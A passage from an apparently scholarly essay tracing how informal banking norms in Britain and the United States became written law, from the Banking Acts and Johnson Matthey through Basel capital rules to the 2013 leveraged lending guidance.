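The Act divided deposit-takers into "recognised banks" and "licensed institutions". The Bank could demand information from a licensed institution, but it relied on recognised banks to keep supplying information voluntarily. The Bank had wanted a law that preserved what it called a "progressive, participative and personal" system. If formal penalties can erode scruples, a legislator might reasonably avoid imposing them on firms that still have scruples.

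The lighter tier was meant to recognise prudence, but it also gave ambitious firms a reason to take imprudent risks. A Treasury minister complained in 1986 that many institutions had expanded and diversified too quickly in order to qualify for it (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 1986).

### Johnson Matthey Bankers

Johnson Matthey Bankers (JMB), a recognised bank, belonged to a metals group almost two centuries old and was one of the five firms that set London's gold price each day. When the metals markets went quiet in 1981, it turned to commercial lending, and its loans grew from $47 million to more than $420 million in four years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Shock Waves Rock Financial Community* reported in 1985. It lent to customers whom other banks had turned away, seldom checked their credit and often took no security. It had lent 120 per cent of its capital to two customers, although a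 prudent bank would lend no more than 10 per cent of its net worth to one.

The Bank asked about some of these loans in the second half of 1983 and accepted JMB's assurances. In March 1984 JMB failed to send in its quarterly accounts. The Bank waited until June to look at two quarters together. On 1 October it bought JMB for £1 to prevent a run on the other gold dealers. Lawson, by then Chancellor, estimated the eventual losses at £248 million (Hansard, 1985). JMB's own capital, reserves and provisions covered £130 million of this and its parent company covered £50 million. The Bank split the remaining £68 million equally with a group of private banks and gold dealers.

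Lawson told the Commons that supervisors had relied heavily on the integrity of those who ran recognised banks, and that most of these banks had deserved that trust. JMB had reported late and persistently misreported. This makes it a better example of a bank ceasing to follow the norm than the fringe companies, which had never belonged to the group that upheld it. But JMB was one of about 290 banks in its tier, and the supervisors made it easier for JMB to break the norm by taking no action over a missing return.

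The Banking Act 1987 abolished the two tiers. As the minister presented the bill, its main new duties were these:

- A bank had to report any exposure to one borrower, or to connected borrowers, above 10 per cent of its capital, and to notify the Bank before going above 25 per cent. Deliberate failure to do so became a crime.
- Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gave supervisors materially false or misleading information also committed a crime.
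- Auditors could pass information about a bank to its supervisor without breaching confidentiality. If the accountancy profession did not write satisfactory guidance on when to do so, the Treasury could impose rules.

The bill also gave outside members a majority on a new Board of Banking Supervision and required the Bank to tell the Chancellor whenever it rejected their advice.

Much of the old informal system survived within the new statutory one. The minister expected banks to go on supplying most information voluntarily, with the statutory powers held in reserve. When an MP suggested that 25 per cent was too generous, Lawson replied that it was a guideline in a flexible system, and that rigid rules in the United States had not saved Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank. The Deputy Governor argued in the Bank of England's *Supervision and central banking* (1987) that the Bank's authority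 as a central bank still added to its influence as a supervisor, apart from any powers in the Act.

### The rulebooks of 1986 and the return to principles

Parliament regulated brokers, fund managers and sellers of life insurance differently. The Financial Services Act 1986 required everyone in the investment business to obtain authorisation. Ministers could delegate most of their powers to a private company, the Securities and Investments Board (SIB). The SIB recognised self-regulating organisations, which wrote and enforced rules for their own members. The system came into force in April 1988.

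Firms soon complained that the rulebooks were long, legalistic and expensive to follow. The Act's design helps to explain why. *Regulators as Rule Makers* (Black, 1993) notes that each organisation's rules had to protect investors to a standard "equivalent" to the SIB's. The safest way to show equivalence was to copy the SIB's detailed rules. Investors who lost money could also sue over a breach, so rules meant to guide traders had to be precise enough for a court.

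In 1989 Parliament amended the Act and separated these functions. The table follows Black and the minister's outline in Hansard (1989).

| Type of text | What followed from a breach |
|---|---|
| Statement of principle | Disciplinary action or intervention by the regulator, but no claim for damages |
| Rule that the SIB designated for all firms | Private investors who lost money could sue |
| Code of practice | A tribunal could take it into account as evidence |
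| Guidance | No breach in itself, but possible evidence that the firm had broken a rule |

The SIB issued ten principles and forty core rules, but by 1993 it had issued no codes. An old-fashioned banker would have found little new in a principle requiring firms to act with integrity. But he had once faced only the disapproval of his peers and the Governor, and now his firm could face a disciplinary hearing.

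This was only a partial return to principles. The organisations kept their own rules, and their members now had to follow these as well as the SIB's. The more important change may have been to the test an organisation had to meet. Its rules, principles and guidance together now had to give "adequate" protection, rather than match the SIB's clause by clause, and the SIB could consider what they cost firms to follow.

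### Principles and Northern Rock

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), an international bank where investigators found large-scale fraud, collapsed in July 1991, four years after the Banking Act 1987. The Bank of England then lent to a series of smaller British banks to keep them going, because it feared what a spokesman called a domino effect (European Sources Online). *When the Bank of England rescued Midland* (Horwood, 2020) recounts that the Bank also rescued Midland, one of the largest clearing banks, so discreetly that even senior Treasury officials did not know. The Bank could still save a major bank by private arrangement twelve years after the first Banking Act.

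In 1997 Gordon Brown, the new Labour Chancellor, moved banking supervision from the Bank to the former SIB, renamed the Financial Services Authority (FSA). Samuel sees this partly as a response to BCCI and partly as something the Bank gave up in return for its new independence over interest rates. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 replaced the self-regulating organisations with the FSA, a single statutory regulator, and let it fine people for market abuse without a criminal prosecution.

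The FSA then moved back towards general wording. *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) describes how it applied one set of principles to both banks and investment firms, and by 2007 was proposing to rely much more on them and much less on detailed rules. In the same years, politicians praised the FSA's "light touch", which concerns how strictly a regulator checks compliance rather than how it words its demands. A regulator can be strict or lax in enforcing both general principles and detailed rules, although people often treat principles-based regulation and a light touch as one policy.

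Black (2008) argued that principles-based regulation can help to build trust between a regulator and firms, but only if the core of that trust already exists. A firm told to treat customers "fairly" must try in good faith to work out what this means, and must believe that the regulator won't punish an honest interpretation in hindsight. The old City had not faced this difficulty, because the Discount Office had known its bankers for years. The FSA supervised thousands of firms, and most had no such relationship with it.

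Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that made long-term loans with money it borrowed for short periods in the wholesale markets. London and County had depended on the same kind of funding. The markets closed to Northern Rock in the summer of 2007, and in September its depositors queued to withdraw their savings. Northedge (2007) wrote in *How the Governor lost his eyebrows*, a column dated the same week, that it was "no longer the Bank of England's job" to rescue banks that ran out of money. The Bank still lent to Northern Rock, which the government nationalised in February 2008.

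The crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation, but *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) observes that detailed rules "did not fare much better". For example, a bank could satisfy precise capital rules and still run out of cash. It is therefore hard to blame only the way the rules were worded.

The Financial Services Act 2012 abolished the FSA and returned the supervision of banks to the Bank of England, through a new subsidiary called the Prudential Regulation Authority. A separate Financial Conduct Authority took over policing conduct. The Act also made it a crime to mislead the markets about benchmark interest rates, and new rules on senior managers' personal responsibility came later. The new supervisors promised to rely, as the Discount Office had, more on judgement than on checking compliance with detailed rules, but they could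 also fine a bank or restrict its business.

### Why Parliament wrote the norms down

Weakening adherence to informal norms only partly explains these laws, and it explains some Acts more than others. It matters most for the 1987 Act, in which Parliament abolished the tier of trusted banks after one of them had abused the trust that the tier depended on.

The 1979 Act is a less clear case, because a European Economic Community directive of December 1977 required Britain to license deposit-takers whether or not its bankers behaved. But the directive cannot be the reason the Bank extended its supervision in 1974, three years earlier. The Act's lighter tier also came more from a compromise between the government and the Bank than from the directive. The companies at the centre of the crisis had never accepted the norm, so the main failure was that business had moved to companies the norm did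 not bind.

Foreign entrants may have weakened the informal system without causing any of the scandals that led to the two Banking Acts. London had 53 foreign banks in 1950 and 351 in 1980. An American banker whose career depended on New York had less to fear from the City's disapproval, like the newcomers in Scott's utilities sector. But most of the fringe banks were British, and JMB was one of London's most established banks.

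The timing also limits how far the new entrants can explain the 1986 Act. The "Big Bang" reforms, which opened the Stock Exchange to outside owners and ended its fixed commissions, took full effect on 27 October 1986. The Act became law in November, so legislators could have been preparing for the newcomers but were not reacting to their conduct. The government also legislated to protect investors while promoting London as a financial centre.

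Politics mattered in every case. After the JMB rescue, for example, the Bank put another £100 million into JMB without telling Lawson, who then gave the Commons an incomplete account. He admitted he should have known. Relying on informal discretion is less attractive to a minister who has to answer for the result in public.

The political scientist Michael Moran saw these episodes as parts of a wider change. He had studied the politics of banking in the 1980s before turning to regulation in general (Gamble, *Michael Moran, 1946–2018*, 2021). His book *The British Regulatory State* (2003) traces "club" regulation to the Victorians. Business and professional elites, afraid of the state and of a growing electorate, arranged to govern themselves in private. The arrangement broke down in the late twentieth century, and the state replaced it with explicit standards, reporting and central control.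 On this view, JMB mattered so much because outsiders had stopped accepting that insiders should judge each other.

Moran's account explains why professions and sports bodies lost much of their self-government in the same period, which a history of bank failures cannot. In *Regulation*, Moran (2010) also criticises what replaced self-government, calling the turn to legal command "dysfunctional" in key respects.

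Free-market writers give a different account of the Stock Exchange. *Regulation without the state* describes it as a private regulator that the market produced and the government shut down for being anti-competitive. If that is right, the exchange's rules ended because officials objected to them, even if members still followed them. Moran can reply that officials would not have interfered while the club had its old authority, but then almost any reform would confirm his theory.

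A more serious objection to Moran's account is that the club continued after its supposed end. The Bank kept its informal style under the 1987 Act and rescued Midland in private, and "light touch" supervision gave bankers back some of their old freedom. Moran's argument that the club lost its public legitimacy is more convincing than his argument that its methods disappeared.

### Failures before and after

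Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these Acts changed the number of bank failures or the conduct of bankers. A before-and-after comparison would mislead, because the Acts came at the same time as deregulation, new markets and swings in property prices. There was also no control group to compare the City with.

The available figures mostly measure supervisory effort. The number of supervisory staff rose more than fourfold between 1973 and 1978, and by more than 60 per cent again after JMB. Counts of bank failures are harder to interpret because other conditions also changed. Britain had no severe banking crisis in the first decades of the twentieth century, when supervision was informal, but banks then held over 30 per cent of their assets in liquid form and competed less. Goodhart, Llewellyn and Hartmann, writing for the Bank of England (1997), judged that banking problems in the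 previous 15 years had been the worst since the 1930s. Each Banking Act was in force for part of that period, but their judgement does not separate the effect of the law from that of the riskier markets it was meant to control.

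## American bank capital: from examiners' judgement to legal minimums

*Bank Capital Standards* (Federal Reserve History, 2024) defines a bank's capital as the difference between its assets and its liabilities. If a bank funds $100 of loans with $94 of deposits and $6 of its shareholders' money, it can lose $6 on the loans before depositors are at risk.

Until the early 1980s, American examiners decided case by case whether a bank had enough capital, much as the Discount Office judged London's banks. But anyone can read a bank's capital off its balance sheet, so the American record of how far banks followed the norm before it became law is much better than London's.

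### Ample capital as a norm

Before the mid-1930s, banks had strong private reasons to keep plenty of capital. Depositors could lose their savings in a failure, so they had reason to avoid weak banks. Under "double liability", shareholders of a failed national bank could lose their investment and then have to pay in the same amount again. Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, and double liability had ended by 1935. Tufts and Moloney (2022), in *The History of Supervisory Expectations for Capital Adequacy*, find it unsurprising that capital then fell relative to assets. In terms of the compliance inequality, the government had reduced *s*, the social cost of running a bank on thin capital, because insured depositors no longer had much reason to avoid weak banks.

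That left examiners to uphold the norm, and their agencies disagreed about what it was. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, said in 1939 that every bank should have capital of at least 10 per cent of the appraised value of its assets. In 1956 the Federal Reserve, the central bank, introduced a worksheet that assigned more capital to riskier assets, but told examiners to treat the result as an initial presumption. In 1962 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, listed eight factors for assessing capital. They included the quality of management and the "quality and character of ownership", but no capital ratio.

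In the 1970s the agencies sorted banks into peer groups, set a target ratio for each group and adjusted it for individual banks, according to the FDIC's *History of the Eighties*. No bank faced a specific legal minimum. Another weakness of peer comparison is that no bank looks out of line if capital falls across its whole group.

Capital ratios fell, especially at the largest banks. At the end of 1974, capital was 3.89 per cent of assets at national banks with at least $5 billion of assets, compared with 6.47 per cent at smaller ones. Tufts and Moloney also report that the ratio for all national banks fell from 14.2 per cent in 1961 to 7.8 per cent in 1975. These figures look too high beside those for 1974, probably because they exclude cash and Treasury securities from assets.

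Banks also stretched the definition of capital. In 1963 the OCC let national banks count subordinated debt as capital, which a failed bank repays only after it has paid its depositors. This debt protects depositors once a bank has failed, but it can't absorb losses while the bank is open. From the late 1960s banks increasingly used it to bolster their capital.

Two large bank failures then embarrassed the OCC: United States National Bank of San Diego in 1973 and Franklin National Bank of New York, the country's twentieth-largest bank, in 1974. In January 1976 the Washington Post reported that Citibank and Chase Manhattan were on the OCC's secret list of problem banks, and the Senate held hearings. The Comptroller replied that banks were still covering their loan losses out of profits. This was a reasonable defence, because a falling capital ratio does not prove that a bank is imprudent. Still,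 banks were clearly following the norm less closely before anyone codified it, and the evidence for this is clearer than in London.

### The guidelines of 1981

The agencies began work on a uniform standard in 1979, but banks resisted, and the OCC backed away from a stricter definition of capital in 1980. In December 1981 the Federal Reserve and the OCC adopted numerical guidelines. They expected banks with assets of $1 billion to $15 billion to keep "primary" capital, mostly shareholders' money and reserves against bad loans, above 5 per cent of assets. Smaller banks had to keep at least 6 per cent.

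The 17 largest banks had no numerical minimum, although they were mainly responsible for the decline. Regulators expected them to improve and implied that they would set minimums if the banks didn't. Britain's Banking Act of 1979 had been similarly lenient towards "recognised banks". The FDIC thought it unfair to vary the standard by size, so it adopted a threshold of 6 per cent for all the banks it supervised and did not count subordinated debt as capital.

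These guidelines were soft law. A dispute with a small Texas bank, which began before the agencies adopted them, showed how hard it was for a regulator to enforce its view about capital in court.

### First National Bank of Bellaire

In May 1981 the OCC ordered the First National Bank of Bellaire to raise its equity from 5.28 per cent of assets to at least 7 per cent. A statute let the OCC order banks to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices, and the OCC argued that operating with so little capital was such a practice. The bank appealed, and the Fifth Circuit set the capital demand aside by two votes to one in *First National Bank of Bellaire v. Comptroller of the Currency* (1983).

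The OCC's expert had two main arguments. The first was that Bellaire would outgrow its capital. The majority gave this forecast little weight because he had assumed growth of 21 per cent a year, while the OCC's own examiner expected 10 to 15 per cent. The second was that Bellaire ranked near the bottom of its peer group. The majority answered that all the banks in the group, including Bellaire, might be safe even though most held more capital than Bellaire did. They added that the average for all banks in 1979 was 5.45 per cent, which the OCC had found acceptable. The OCC's examiner had also given Bellaire the highest rating for its assets, earnings and liquidity.

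Judge Tate dissented. He noted that capital exists to absorb unforeseen losses, so good recent earnings prove little, since an imprudent manager may have been lucky. He also pointed out that two-thirds of the loans the OCC had reviewed lacked adequate collateral or documentation. In his view, his colleagues had substituted their own judgement for the Comptroller's.

The same judges upheld most of the other charges, which rested on specific statutory limits. For example, the bank had lent a senior vice-president $48,000 for a mortgage when the limit was $30,000. The judges found a violation even though Congress's new limit of $60,000 took effect about two weeks later. Written limits made violations easy to prove, but to enforce the norm of ample capital, the OCC had to show that a particular shortfall was dangerous, which few supervisors could do for a bank that was still making money.

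The decision also illustrates Scott's point that courts apply their own general principles to a regulator's rules. Supervisors use peer comparison to decide which banks to examine more closely. The majority accepted that use but wanted more before letting the OCC compel a bank to raise money.

### Binding minimums

Later in 1983 Congress passed the International Lending Supervision Act. It required each agency to set minimum levels of capital, and allowed it to treat any shortfall as an unsafe practice in itself. A regulator in the OCC's position no longer had to prove that 5.28 per cent endangered a bank, only that it was below the minimum.

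The agencies could now issue "capital directives", which ordered a bank to reach its minimum. According to American Banker's *Capital Directives*, Congress expressly designed this power to overrule the Bellaire decision, and the same appeals court later held that it could not review an FDIC decision to issue a directive. Congress extended the law of bank capital by taking judges out of it, so two of Blichner and Molander's dimensions, law's expansion and judicial power, moved in opposite directions.

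Tufts and Moloney, who work at the OCC, call the Bellaire case the catalyst for legal minimums, but the FDIC's history gives more weight to the debt crisis in developing countries. Large American banks had lent heavily to governments that could no longer pay, and many in Congress thought stricter capital standards would have limited the damage. The banks resisted closer supervision of such lending, which made legislators more determined. Before the Act passed, the Federal Reserve and the OCC extended the 5 per cent standard to the largest banks.

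In 1985 all three agencies adopted minimums of 5.5 per cent for primary capital and 6 per cent for total capital, which could include a limited amount of subordinated debt and similar instruments. The OCC's version took up eight pages.

### Did the minimums raise capital?

Furlong (1988), in *Changes in Bank Risk-Taking*, followed 98 large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Their average ratio of primary capital to assets rose from between 4 and 5 per cent in 1980 to about 6.5 per cent in 1986.

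Over the same years, however, their assets became riskier. Furlong used share prices to estimate how much the return on each company's assets varied, and found that the average had doubled between 1981 and 1986. To see which change mattered more, he calculated how far a company's return would have to fall to wipe out its equity:

*Z* = (1 + expected return on equity) / standard deviation of that return

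For example, a company with an expected return of 15 per cent and a standard deviation of 25 per cent has a *Z* of 4.6. If the standard deviation rises to 35 per cent, *Z* falls to 3.3, and failure becomes more likely. The average *Z* of the 98 companies fell significantly, so Furlong concluded that they were more likely to fail in 1986 than in 1981, despite their extra capital.

Furlong rejects the idea that the new rules caused the extra risk by forcing companies to raise capital. A bank that must fund more of its lending with shareholders' money might choose riskier loans to keep up its return on equity. If the rules had had this effect, risk should have risen most at the 24 companies whose capital in 1981 was below the later minimum, but it did not.

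His comparison can't rule out that the uniform ratio let all 98 companies take more risk, including those that already had enough capital. Examiners used to ask for more capital from banks with riskier loans, and a uniform ratio may have made it harder for them to do so. Cash and government securities did shrink as a share of assets in both groups after 1981. They shrank more at the 24 companies with too little capital, but their decline at those companies had started before the guidelines.

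It is also hard to say how much of the extra capital came from regulation. Most of the companies with the lowest ratios were multinationals, and investors who worried about loans to developing countries would have pressed the same companies to add capital. Wall and Peterson (1987), in *The effect of capital adequacy guidelines on large bank holding companies*, tried to separate the two influences statistically and concluded that regulation was stronger at most large companies. Their result depends on how well they modelled what investors would have demanded without the rules, which nobody could observe.

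### Letters of credit and Basel I

The ratios of the early 1980s compared capital with the assets on a bank's balance sheet. A standby letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if its customer does not, exposes the bank to much the same risk as a loan. But it stayed off the balance sheet until the customer defaulted, so it required no capital. At the multinational banks, letters of credit grew from 5.8 per cent of assets at the end of 1981 to 11.5 per cent in mid-1985.

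The FDIC's history attributes much of this growth in off-balance-sheet business to the enforceable ratios. It cites an estimate that counting standby letters as assets would have cut the primary capital ratio of 12 large banks by about 11 per cent in early 1985. A cut of that size would turn a ratio of 5.5 per cent into about 4.9 per cent, below the new minimum. The regulators knew this and were calling the 1985 rules inadequate before they had finished them.

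The uniform ratio's second fault was that it required as much capital for a Treasury bond as for a loan to a property speculator. American regulators developed an alternative with the Bank of England and then the Bank of Japan, and took it to the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from twelve countries. The committee's 1988 agreement, now known as Basel I, required capital of 8 per cent of "risk-weighted" assets by the end of 1992. At least half of this had to be Tier 1 capital, mainly common shares and retained profits. Tufts and Moloney give the main American weights.

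| Asset | Risk weight | Capital required per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury securities | 0% | $0 |
| General-obligation bonds of states and municipalities | 20% | $1.60 |
| Most home mortgages | 50% | $4.00 |
| Most other loans | 100% | $8.00 |

Basel I also counted off-balance-sheet promises by converting each into an equivalent amount of loans. Banks were reportedly issuing standby letters of credit more cautiously by early 1987, before the agreement was final.

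Bargaining partly determined the weights. The Federal Reserve wanted 100 per cent for home mortgages and settled for 50. The weights were also crude, since a loan to the safest company required the same $8 of capital per $100 as a loan to a struggling one. The FDIC had objected to such weights half a century earlier, arguing that banks would buy more of any type of asset that supervisors favoured.

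American regulators therefore kept a simple ratio of capital to total assets, the leverage ratio, alongside the new one. The FDIC wanted to keep it at 6 per cent to protect the insurance fund. The OCC wanted 3 per cent, because a high leverage ratio would discourage banks from holding safe assets, for which the new rule required little capital. They compromised on 3 per cent for the soundest banks and 4 to 5 per cent for most others.

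Under a 1991 statute, a bank automatically faces increasingly severe restrictions as its capital ratios fall below set thresholds, and its regulator has less discretion to be lenient. In Teubner's terms, Congress had stopped trusting supervisors' judgement as well as bankers'.

Despite the 1980s minimums, 581 national banks failed from 1985 to 1993. The next 15 years were calm, and only one national bank in a hundred had a Tier 1 ratio below 7 per cent, although 6 per cent was enough to count as "well capitalized". This suggests that most banks were not treating the legal figure as a target. But the count gives a small bank the same weight as Citibank, and the ratio measures capital against assets as the rule defined them.

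### A loan that leaves the balance sheet

Under Basel I, a bank that lends $100 million to a company needs $8 million of capital. It can sell the loan to a vehicle, a separate legal entity with no staff and almost no capital. The vehicle pays for the loan by selling commercial paper, short-term debt that it must replace every few weeks. Investors would hesitate to buy this paper unless they were sure of repayment, so the bank gives the vehicle a liquidity line, a promise to provide the cash if the vehicle can't sell new paper.

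Basel I required no capital for most commitments of up to one year, so banks offered 364-day liquidity lines and renewed them. American regulators partly closed this gap in 2004 by counting 10 per cent of such a line as a loan. The last row of the table shows what happens if the loan loses $5 million of its value, investors stop buying the paper, and the bank has to take over the loan at its full price.

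| | Loan on the balance sheet | Vehicle, Basel I | Vehicle, American rule from 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that counts as a loan | $100 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Capital required at 8% | $8 million | $0 | $0.8 million |
| Capital left after a $5 million loss | $3 million | –$5 million | –$4.2 million |

The bank bears the same loss in all three columns. When the loan is in a vehicle, most or all of the loss has to come out of capital that the bank was holding against something else. Under the 2004 rule, the $8 million of capital required for one loan on the balance sheet would be enough for ten such loans in vehicles.

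A liquidity line usually covered only assets that had not defaulted, so banks could argue that investors would bear the loss on a bad loan and that the lower charge was therefore justified. But the paper matured so quickly that investors could take their money back as soon as they became nervous, well before a default.

*Securitization without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) studied these vehicles, which banks had used for $1.3 trillion of assets in the run-up to the financial crisis. When investors stopped buying the vehicles' commercial paper in 2007, most of the losses stayed with the banks. Banks with less capital had made more use of guarantees that reduced their capital requirements, which suggests that banks used the vehicles partly as creative compliance, to avoid the rule.

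### Letting banks measure their own risk

The Basel Committee tried to make the weights less crude by relying on banks' own estimates. From 1996 a bank could use its own model to calculate the capital it needed for its trading. Basel II, published in 2004, extended this to ordinary loans. With its supervisor's approval, a bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default, how much the borrower would owe at that point, how much the bank would lose, and when the loan was due. A formula turned these inputs into a capital requirement.

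A lower estimate of the probability of default reduces the capital requirement, so banks had an incentive to estimate low. Supervisors had to approve the models but knew less about them than the people who built them. The United States adopted Basel II only in December 2007, for its largest banks and with a long transition, so the best evidence on these models comes from Europe.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German banks, which moved their loans to the new system in stages, so they could compare loans whose capital requirement depended on a model with loans still under the older rules. Banks systematically underestimated defaults on the model-based loans, and the underestimate was greater at banks that had more to gain from it. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew the risk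 was higher than the models implied.

The errors were larger where they were more profitable. Bad luck would not explain this, although a model built in good faith can also be wrong, particularly if its builders had data only from good years. But a bank that picks whichever of several defensible models gives the lowest capital requirement will underestimate risk on average, even if it never deliberately lies.

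### Repairs after 2008

More than 500 American banks failed in the crisis and its aftermath, and regulators then closed several of the gaps. In 2011 they began requiring large banks to meet the higher of the requirements produced by their models and by the standard weights. A 2013 rule introduced a minimum of 4.5 per cent for common equity, which excludes debt-like instruments, and a buffer of 2.5 points on top. A bank that dips into the buffer has to limit its dividends and bonuses.

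The same rule created a supplementary leverage ratio for the largest banks. It requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3 per cent of a total that includes most off-balance-sheet promises at face value. In the worked example, the $100 million liquidity line would need $3 million of capital instead of $0.8 million, whatever its risk weight. In 2014 regulators adopted a further rule, effective from 2018, that required the main banking subsidiaries of the eight or so largest groups to hold 6 per cent to count as well capitalised. At that level, the same line would need $6 million.

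These repairs weaken the claim that written capital rules are futile. Each one made a known way around the rules more expensive, and requirements are much higher than before. In 2022 JPMorgan Chase needed common equity of 11.2 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, compared with 7 per cent for a smaller bank. But regulators made the repairs after the losses. Letters of credit had been growing for several years before Basel I covered them, and vehicles with liquidity lines operated for much longer before the crisis exposed them.

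The repairs also made the rules longer. The OCC's grew from eight pages in 1985 to 232 by 2021. Congress responded in 2018 by ordering a simpler option for banks with assets below $10 billion and no complex business. These banks can ignore the risk weights if their leverage ratio is above 9 per cent. About a third of American banks were using this option at the end of 2021. They again have to meet only a single ratio, though a much higher one than in 1985.

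Tufts and Moloney conclude that "messy, hands-on supervision" by examiners is still paramount. Both work for an agency that employs examiners, and examiners' judgement did not stop capital from falling in the 1970s. Their argument is stronger as a claim that capital ratios need to be combined with examiners' judgement than as a case for going back to judgement alone.

Regulators have also come to distrust the models. In 2023 they proposed to stop large banks from using their own models to set capital for credit risk, as part of a package that banks fought because it would have raised their total requirements. In November 2025 the agencies adopted a rule, effective in April 2026, that lowered the supplementary leverage ratio required of the largest groups' banking subsidiaries from 6 per cent to at most 4. The main argument for the change was that the old threshold discouraged banks from holding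 and trading Treasury securities. The OCC had objected to a high leverage ratio on similar grounds in 1989.

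## The 2013 guidance on leveraged loans: a written norm without legal force

American supervisors can enforce a capital minimum because it is law, but a bank may lawfully disregard the guidance they publish. In March 2013 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued guidance on leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt or will have it after borrowing. A typical borrower is a company that a private equity firm is buying mostly with borrowed money. The bank that arranges the loan often sells most of it to other lenders and investors, so it can earn a fee while bearing little of the risk.

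### What the regulators wrote down

The *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (Federal Register, 2013) replaced a more general text of 2001. The regulators meant it to match "sound industry practices", but they thought many lenders had moved away from these. Since 2001 the market had at times grown very rapidly. Loan agreements often lacked meaningful maintenance covenants, the terms that let lenders step in early when a borrower's finances worsen. When investors became less willing to buy risky assets, many banks still had large commitments they had planned to sell.

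The guidance compares a company's debt with its EBITDA (yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). Under one common definition, a loan was leveraged if the borrower's total debt exceeded four times EBITDA, or its senior debt three times. Total debt above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries". Supervisors also commonly looked for evidence that a borrower could repay all its senior secured debt, or at least half its total debt, within five to seven years.

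To see how these tests fit together, suppose a company has EBITDA of $50 million and pays 8 per cent interest, and that its earnings stay level.

| Total debt | First-year interest | Yearly repayment to clear half in seven years | Left for tax and investment in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million (4 times EBITDA) | $16 million | $14 million | $20 million |
| $300 million (6 times) | $24 million | $21 million | $5 million |
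| $350 million (7 times) | $28 million | $25 million | –$3 million |

With debt of seven times EBITDA, the company can't meet the repayment schedule in the first year. But if it paid only 4 per cent interest, it would have $11 million left, so six is not a natural threshold. Some commenters on the draft guidance complained that its numbers looked like "bright lines". The regulators agreed that each bank should define leveraged lending for itself, but kept the numbers to make supervision consistent.

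### How examiners gave the guidance force

The regulators described the guidance as "not a rulemaking action", which exempted it from the analysis of effects on small firms that the law requires for new rules. Yet it set out their "minimum expectations", and the OCC estimated that each of 25 institutions would spend about 1,700 hours a year on the policies and stress tests the guidance called for.

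Examiners could apply the guidance when they rated a bank's loans. If a borrower could repay only by refinancing, examiners would usually give the loan an adverse rating, even if the bank had just made it. Poor controls over leveraged lending could also contribute to a finding that the bank was engaging in "unsafe or unsound" practices, the charge the OCC brought against the Bellaire bank in 1981.

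Short of such a finding, examiners could issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a criticism that they expect the bank's board to deal with. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision* calls MRAs "nonbinding but influential". As early as 1951, a manual for national bank examiners ranked comments on such matters among the most important parts of an examination report.

The guidance thus worked much like the Bank of England Governor's informal signals to banks, except that the American regulators had published their expectations. They could still keep examination records confidential, so outsiders could not check whether examiners treated debt of six times EBITDA as a warning sign or a limit.

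### What banks did, and when

At first, banks seemed to take little notice. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2015) reports research by the Treasury's Office of Financial Research on new large corporate loans. Loans to borrowers with debt above six times EBITDA rose from about 15 per cent of issuance before the guidance to about 33 per cent roughly a year later. These figures cover total issuance, so they do not show which lenders were responsible.

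In November 2014 the regulators published answers to frequently asked questions, some of which made the guidance sound milder. Mondaq's *Update on Leveraged Lending Guidance* (2014) notes that six times EBITDA was not to be a "bright line" test. The official text from the Federal Reserve adds that exceeding three or four times EBITDA did not automatically make a loan leveraged. But in the same text the regulators also told banks not to exclude a loan from the category merely because it funded something other than, say, a buyout.

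Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after these clarifications were issued. A general fall in demand for risky loans would not explain this pattern well, since it should have affected other lenders too.

It is less clear why the clarifications mattered so much. Banks may have learned what the regulators wanted. They may also have concluded, despite the softer wording, that the regulators would keep pressing them. Parents in Haifa may have drawn the opposite conclusion from the small fine.

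### Where the loans went

Kim and colleagues also found that leveraged lending moved to nonbanks, which are lenders, such as investment funds, that do not take deposits and that bank supervisors do not examine. They did not find that nonbanks lent more laxly than banks. However, nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance their growing leveraged lending. The "revolving door" in the paper's title refers to the risk that left the banks, some of which may have returned through these loans.

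A bank that finances a fund still takes less risk than one that makes the same loans itself. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of leveraged loans, bought with $60 million from a bank and $40 million from its investors. The loans can lose 40 per cent of their value before the bank loses anything. The vehicles that banks used before 2008 gave them almost no such protection. The amount of risk that returned to the banks therefore depends on how much the funds borrowed as well as on how many loans they made.

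The regulators had anticipated some of this in the 2013 guidance, which asked banks to count their indirect exposure from financing intermediaries that held leveraged loans. A supervisor could therefore ask a bank about its loans to a fund, but had no similar authority over the fund's own lending. American Banker's *6 policy responses to leveraged lending fears* later reported that most of the heightened risk seemed to lie with nonbanks, and that it was unclear which agency should respond. The Comptroller of the Currency, Joseph Otting, thought banks had "stayed on the rails".

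If the aim was to make banks more careful, the guidance had some success. But the regulators had also warned that badly made loans could endanger the financial system even after a bank sold them, and moving the lending elsewhere does much less to reduce that danger. In a blog post, *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?*, Kim, Plosser and Santos warn that policies aimed at risk across the banking system are more likely to provoke responses with unintended consequences.

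### The withdrawal of the guidance

Opponents of the guidance used the law on rulemaking against it. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can then overturn them. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the guidance counted as a rule under this Act. The regulators had never submitted it to Congress. In 2021 they adopted regulations confirming the limited role of supervisory guidance.

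Neither step withdrew the guidance, and how far examiners changed their behaviour is disputed. According to Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025), members of the House Financial Services Committee complained in November 2025 that examiners were still enforcing it. Those members wanted the guidance withdrawn, and their claim is hard to check because examinations are confidential.

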